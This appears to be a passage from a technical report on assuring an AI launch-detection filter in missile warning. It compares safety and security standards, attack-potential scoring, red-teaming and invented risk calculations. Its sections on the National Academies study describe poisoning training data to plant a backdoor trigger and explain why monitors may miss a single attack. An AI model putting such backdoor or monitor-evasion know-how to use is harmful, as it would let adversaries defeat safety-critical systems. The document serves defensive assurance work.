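IEC chose to keep the safety and security analyses separate. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as TR 63069, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 with the IEC 62443 security standards. Security engineers first establish a "security environment", in which all relevant protections are in place and effective. Safety engineers then evaluate their own functions "based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures".

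The assumption drew strong objections on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, complained that the guidance did not require anyone to check that the security analysis was complete. Ladkin preferred a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, that lists the threats the protections cover. A safety engineer can then see that the protections may not cover a threat missing from the list. Replying to Ladkin in *IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2019) added that the definition did not help anyone build such an environment or prove that they had one.

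Hunter (2019), who belonged to the working group that wrote the guidance, defended the principle in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* but accepted that IEC could have worded it better. Hunter argued that engineers cannot predict how often attackers will succeed, because they do not know all of a system's weaknesses or its attackers' skill. They therefore cannot assure security as firmly as the safety functions it protects. In ordinary fault analysis, engineers who cannot establish a component's failure probability should assume it will fail and rely on other components.

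That rule would be stricter than TR 63069 if applied to the filter. Engineers would have to assume that an enemy can always make the filter discard a launch, and would need another way to detect it. Under TR 63069, they could assume that the protections against disguised launches work, although whether they work is what the buyer most needs to know.

Hunter also warned that security measures can disable a safety function. For example, after an update, security software might misclassify normal activity as an attack and block a railway's signalling controls. Similarly, in a missile-warning detector, a filter used to reject decoys can reject a real missile.

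The dispute extended to IEC 61508. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, describes two rival proposals for the next edition. Ladkin's would require analysts to consider security weaknesses when studying hazards, and to set and meet requirements for dealing with them. The other would omit cybersecurity analysis. The 2025 draft has elements of both, since it requires analysts to consider malevolent actions but they must look elsewhere for ways to deal with them.

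### Grading attackers by effort

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards. Under its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators grade each attack by the effort it requires, called its attack potential, rather than estimating how often attacks will happen. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group for secure devices, lists the range of points for each factor in this grade.

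| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made items) |

The evaluators add up the points and compare the total with the strength of attacker that the product is supposed to resist. For example, an enemy might need years, several kinds of expert and custom-made equipment to build a motor whose light the filter mistakes for a fire. The enemy can launch its own missiles whenever it likes, so opportunity adds no points. If public information is enough, the attack scores 36 out of a possible 57 (19 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 9). If the attack also requires critical secrets about the filter, the score rises to 47, but a spy who obtained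 those secrets would remove most of the extra protection.

A high score is reassuring for a bank card because few thieves will spend six months and hire several experts to copy one. But a government may spend ten years and billions of dollars on a missile force. The scale gives ten years the same 19 points as seven months, so it cannot show whether an attack that is difficult for a criminal would also be difficult for a state.

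Evaluators adapt the factors to particular products, as in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), the current European Union guide. For smartcards, GlobalPlatform lists separate points for finding an attack and for then carrying it out. Time can add up to 6 points for finding the attack and up to 10 for carrying it out. Separating the two would be useful for missile warning, because a disguised motor might take years to design but each copy might cost hardly more than an ordinary motor.

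Common Criteria has no equivalent for AI yet. The ICCC panel *Everything AI and Common Criteria* warned that current methods "might not fully capture" the security of AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, project 26160, is meant to explain how evaluators should apply the existing requirements to AI, and it also considers a new class of requirements. Voting on the proposal closed in November 2025, and a working group has since prepared a draft. For a sensor, the grading would need to include how hard an attack is to produce with real heat or radio waves, as well as how hard it is to calculate.

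### Wartime radar as a guide for AI

The civil methods mainly help engineers prepare for attacks. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that armed forces should also prepare for some attacks to succeed. They compare military AI with the radio and radar equipment of the Second World War, which both sides used knowing that the enemy might defeat it. They conclude that it mattered most how quickly each side noticed that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and fielded a replacement.

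Hamburg fits this description well. The Germans noticed the chaff at once, changed their fighter tactics within three days and demonstrated Würzlaus after 17 days. Adapting an AI system could be even faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks, installing new software a few hours, and training people weeks. They also say that correcting a model for an adversarial example is often trivial once someone has identified it.

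The analogy is convincing for a warning receiver on an aircraft. In a war that lasts months, crews will see missiles that their receivers missed, and specialists can change the software before most flights have taken place. It is less convincing for national missile warning, for three reasons.

A national missile-warning system may have no time to recover from a failure, because a missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes and even a fast repair takes days. Engineers can learn from launches in smaller wars, such as the Iranian missiles that American satellites detected in 2020 and 2024. But Iran's missiles may differ from those of a nuclear power, which has good reason to save its best deception for a major war.

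In peacetime, the defender may not notice that an attack would work. Zhang and colleagues give no timescale for noticing, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Suppose an enemy tests four disguised missiles a year and the filter discards all of them. If analysts recheck a random 1% of discarded tracks, they will see one of those missiles about once every 25 years. They would do much better to start with launches they know about from radar or public announcements and check whether the filter discarded any.

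A red team can also provide a warning that is otherwise missing in peacetime, by designing a disguise and showing that it works. But people may not respond to a demonstration as urgently as to a real defeat. German specialists had known about chaff for at least nine months before Hamburg and had not fielded a remedy.

Finally, the response to a false warning may be irreversible. A wartime German controller who sent a fighter after chaff wasted fuel and an opportunity but could try again the next night, while a government that retaliated for an imaginary nuclear attack could not undo its mistake. Officials can recover some of the controller's room for error by making their first responses reversible, which gives people time to discover the mistake. In June 1980, for example, American bomber crews started their engines and later shut them down.

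### The National Academies on Air Force AI

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed how the Air Force should test AI. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter of its study, partly supports RAND's view that academic research overstates the danger. Most of that research assumes unimpeded access to the model, which the committee considered unlikely given the Air Force's normal protections. But the committee warned that an enemy could develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the Air Force's, or deceive the sensor with camouflage.

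The committee found that defences work against known attacks but "are not effective for novel attacks", and that making a model more robust often reduces its ordinary performance by an amount nobody can yet predict. The later infrared experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first finding is too sweeping, since their best detector also resisted an attack it had not seen in training. But a new kind of flare would differ from known attacks in a much more important way than another small digital change would.

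Backdoors are especially hard to test for because the model behaves normally until it receives a trigger that the enemy chose. The enemy creates a backdoor by planting misleading examples in the training data, and could do this to the filter without breaking into any computer. It could light fires with an unusual flicker for several years, so that the filter learned to treat the flicker as a sign of a fire, and then build the same flicker into a missile's motor.

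The committee called testing every possible trigger intractable. If a track has 30 brightness measurements with ten possible levels each, there are 10³⁰ patterns. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 30 million billion years. The committee therefore suggested using monitors to detect declining performance. Testers would plant a backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the monitor detected it. Such a monitor could expose a backdoor that an enemy used repeatedly, but one that needs several mistakes to detect a decline would be too late for a single attack.

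The committee also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which the owner would save for wartime. Armed forces have long reserved some radar frequencies in the same way, so that an enemy cannot record them in advance. The owner could run a reserve filter silently on everyday tracks to measure its ordinary errors. But an attack that works on one model often works on others trained on similar data, so a useful reserve would have to rely on different data or measurements.

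To protect against intruders, the committee recommended "zero trust", a security policy under which every user, device and program must continually prove its identity. The committee's claim that this covers "much, if not all" of the ways to attack AI is too strong for a warning sensor, because identity checks do not keep out decoys. The committee itself says elsewhere in the chapter that an enemy could use deception despite strong cyber defences.

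### The same filter under both practices

A civil safety engineer and a military ECCM specialist would ask the filter's developers for different evidence.

| | Functional safety | ECCM practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The filter discards at most 1% of real launches | The filter passes launches that a particular enemy has tried to disguise |
| Information needed | Recorded launches and harmless tracks from every season and region | Intelligence on the enemy's motors, decoys and lasers |
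| Main test | Many recordings that the developers have not used | A red team that sees the results and changes its disguise |
| After an update | Repeat the earlier tests and look for new errors | Let the red team attack the new version |
| Likely to miss | A launch that an enemy has made unlike the recordings | Rare natural events, mistakes by staff, and disguises unknown to intelligence |

Testers need 299 launches without an error to support the functional-safety claim with 95% confidence, which would take about 15 years of recordings at 20 launches a year. They can add simulated launches, but then they need evidence that the simulation is realistic.

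Even 15 years of perfect results would be weaker evidence once an enemy changed its missiles' motors. Red-team tests address such changes directly, but a team that tested only against jammers and decoys would have had no reason to point the Greenland radar at the moon. Its tests also would not have prevented someone at NORAD from connecting a simulation to the live displays in 1979.

A computer can quickly replay every recorded launch through a new filter, which easily resolves part of the conflict between fast corrections and careful safety checks. Retesting attacks takes longer, because the red team has to search for new disguises that may work against the new version even if the old one fails.

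### An improvement factor for the filter

Johnston's improvement factor compares how much jamming power an enemy needs with and without an ECCM technique. A similar factor for the filter could compare what an enemy must spend, before and after a defence, to make it miss the same share of launches:

improvement factor = 10 log₁₀ (cost with the defence / cost without it)

This would fit the advice in HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a software library that tests AI under attack. It recommends judging an attack by its effect on performance as a function of effort, such as the size of the changes or the number of times the attacker queries the model. For a missile-warning filter, effort would also include money, time and test flights.

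Suppose the enemy wants the filter to discard half of its missiles. All the costs below are invented.

| Method | Cost without the defence | Cost with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the motor | $2 million | $20 million |
| Light fires around the launcher | $5 million | $5 million |
| Dazzle the satellite with a laser | $30 million | $30 million |

The defence makes an altered motor ten times as expensive, an increase of 10 decibels. But the enemy can light fires instead, so the cost of its cheapest attack rises only from $2 million to $5 million, a factor of 2.5, or 4 decibels. A developer who tested only altered motors could truthfully report 10 decibels, although the buyer would get 4. If the enemy then found a method that cost $1 million, its cheapest attack would cost less than the $2 million the buyer had assumed before paying for the defence.

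Dorje and colleagues' body-scanner experiments show that researchers can measure something similar in power instead of money. On average, hiding an object from the learned algorithms took 20 times as much power as hiding it from the classical ones, or 13 decibels more. Using the median for the learned algorithms lowers the difference to about 10 decibels.

A factor also doesn't show whether the enemy can afford the attack. If the enemy has 500 missiles, even the $20 million motor adds only $40,000 to the cost of each. The same factor might stop a small armed group with a few missiles and little money for testing.

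### Adding the risks together

A buyer might still want one figure for the whole risk. The simplest calculation is

serious misses a year = natural errors a year + chance of attack × chance that it succeeds

Suppose two undisguised missiles a year threaten the people the system protects. All figures in this calculation are invented. The filter discards 1% of such missiles by accident, so natural errors cause 0.02 serious misses a year, or two in a century. If an enemy launches a disguised attack, the filter has a 50% chance of discarding it.

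Suppose a defence reduces that chance to 5% but doubles accidental errors to 2%, since robust models often perform worse on ordinary data. Whether the defence helps depends on how often the enemy attacks.

| Chance of a disguised attack in a year | Serious misses in 100 years, without the defence | Serious misses in 100 years, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
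| 1 in 10 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 27.0 | 6.5 |

Engineers can estimate the natural errors from recordings, and red teams can estimate how often known disguises succeed, though not unknown ones. Nobody can estimate the chance of attack from past data, because it depends on what a government will decide in a crisis that has not happened. In this example, varying that chance can change the total more than tenfold.

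The two designs are equally good when the chance of attack is about 1 in 22 a year (0.02 / 0.45), so the buyer may only need to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower. But in the table, a disguised attack counts as one miss, the same as a missile discarded by accident. If the attack would do a hundred times as much harm, the defence is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above about 1 in 2,250 a year.

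By reducing the chance that an attack succeeds, the filter may also make an attack less likely, which the table leaves out. An enemy whose disguises keep failing has less reason to attack than one who finds a disguise that works half the time. The filter may also lead the enemy to look for another method, and the 5% would not apply to that method until a red team had tried it.
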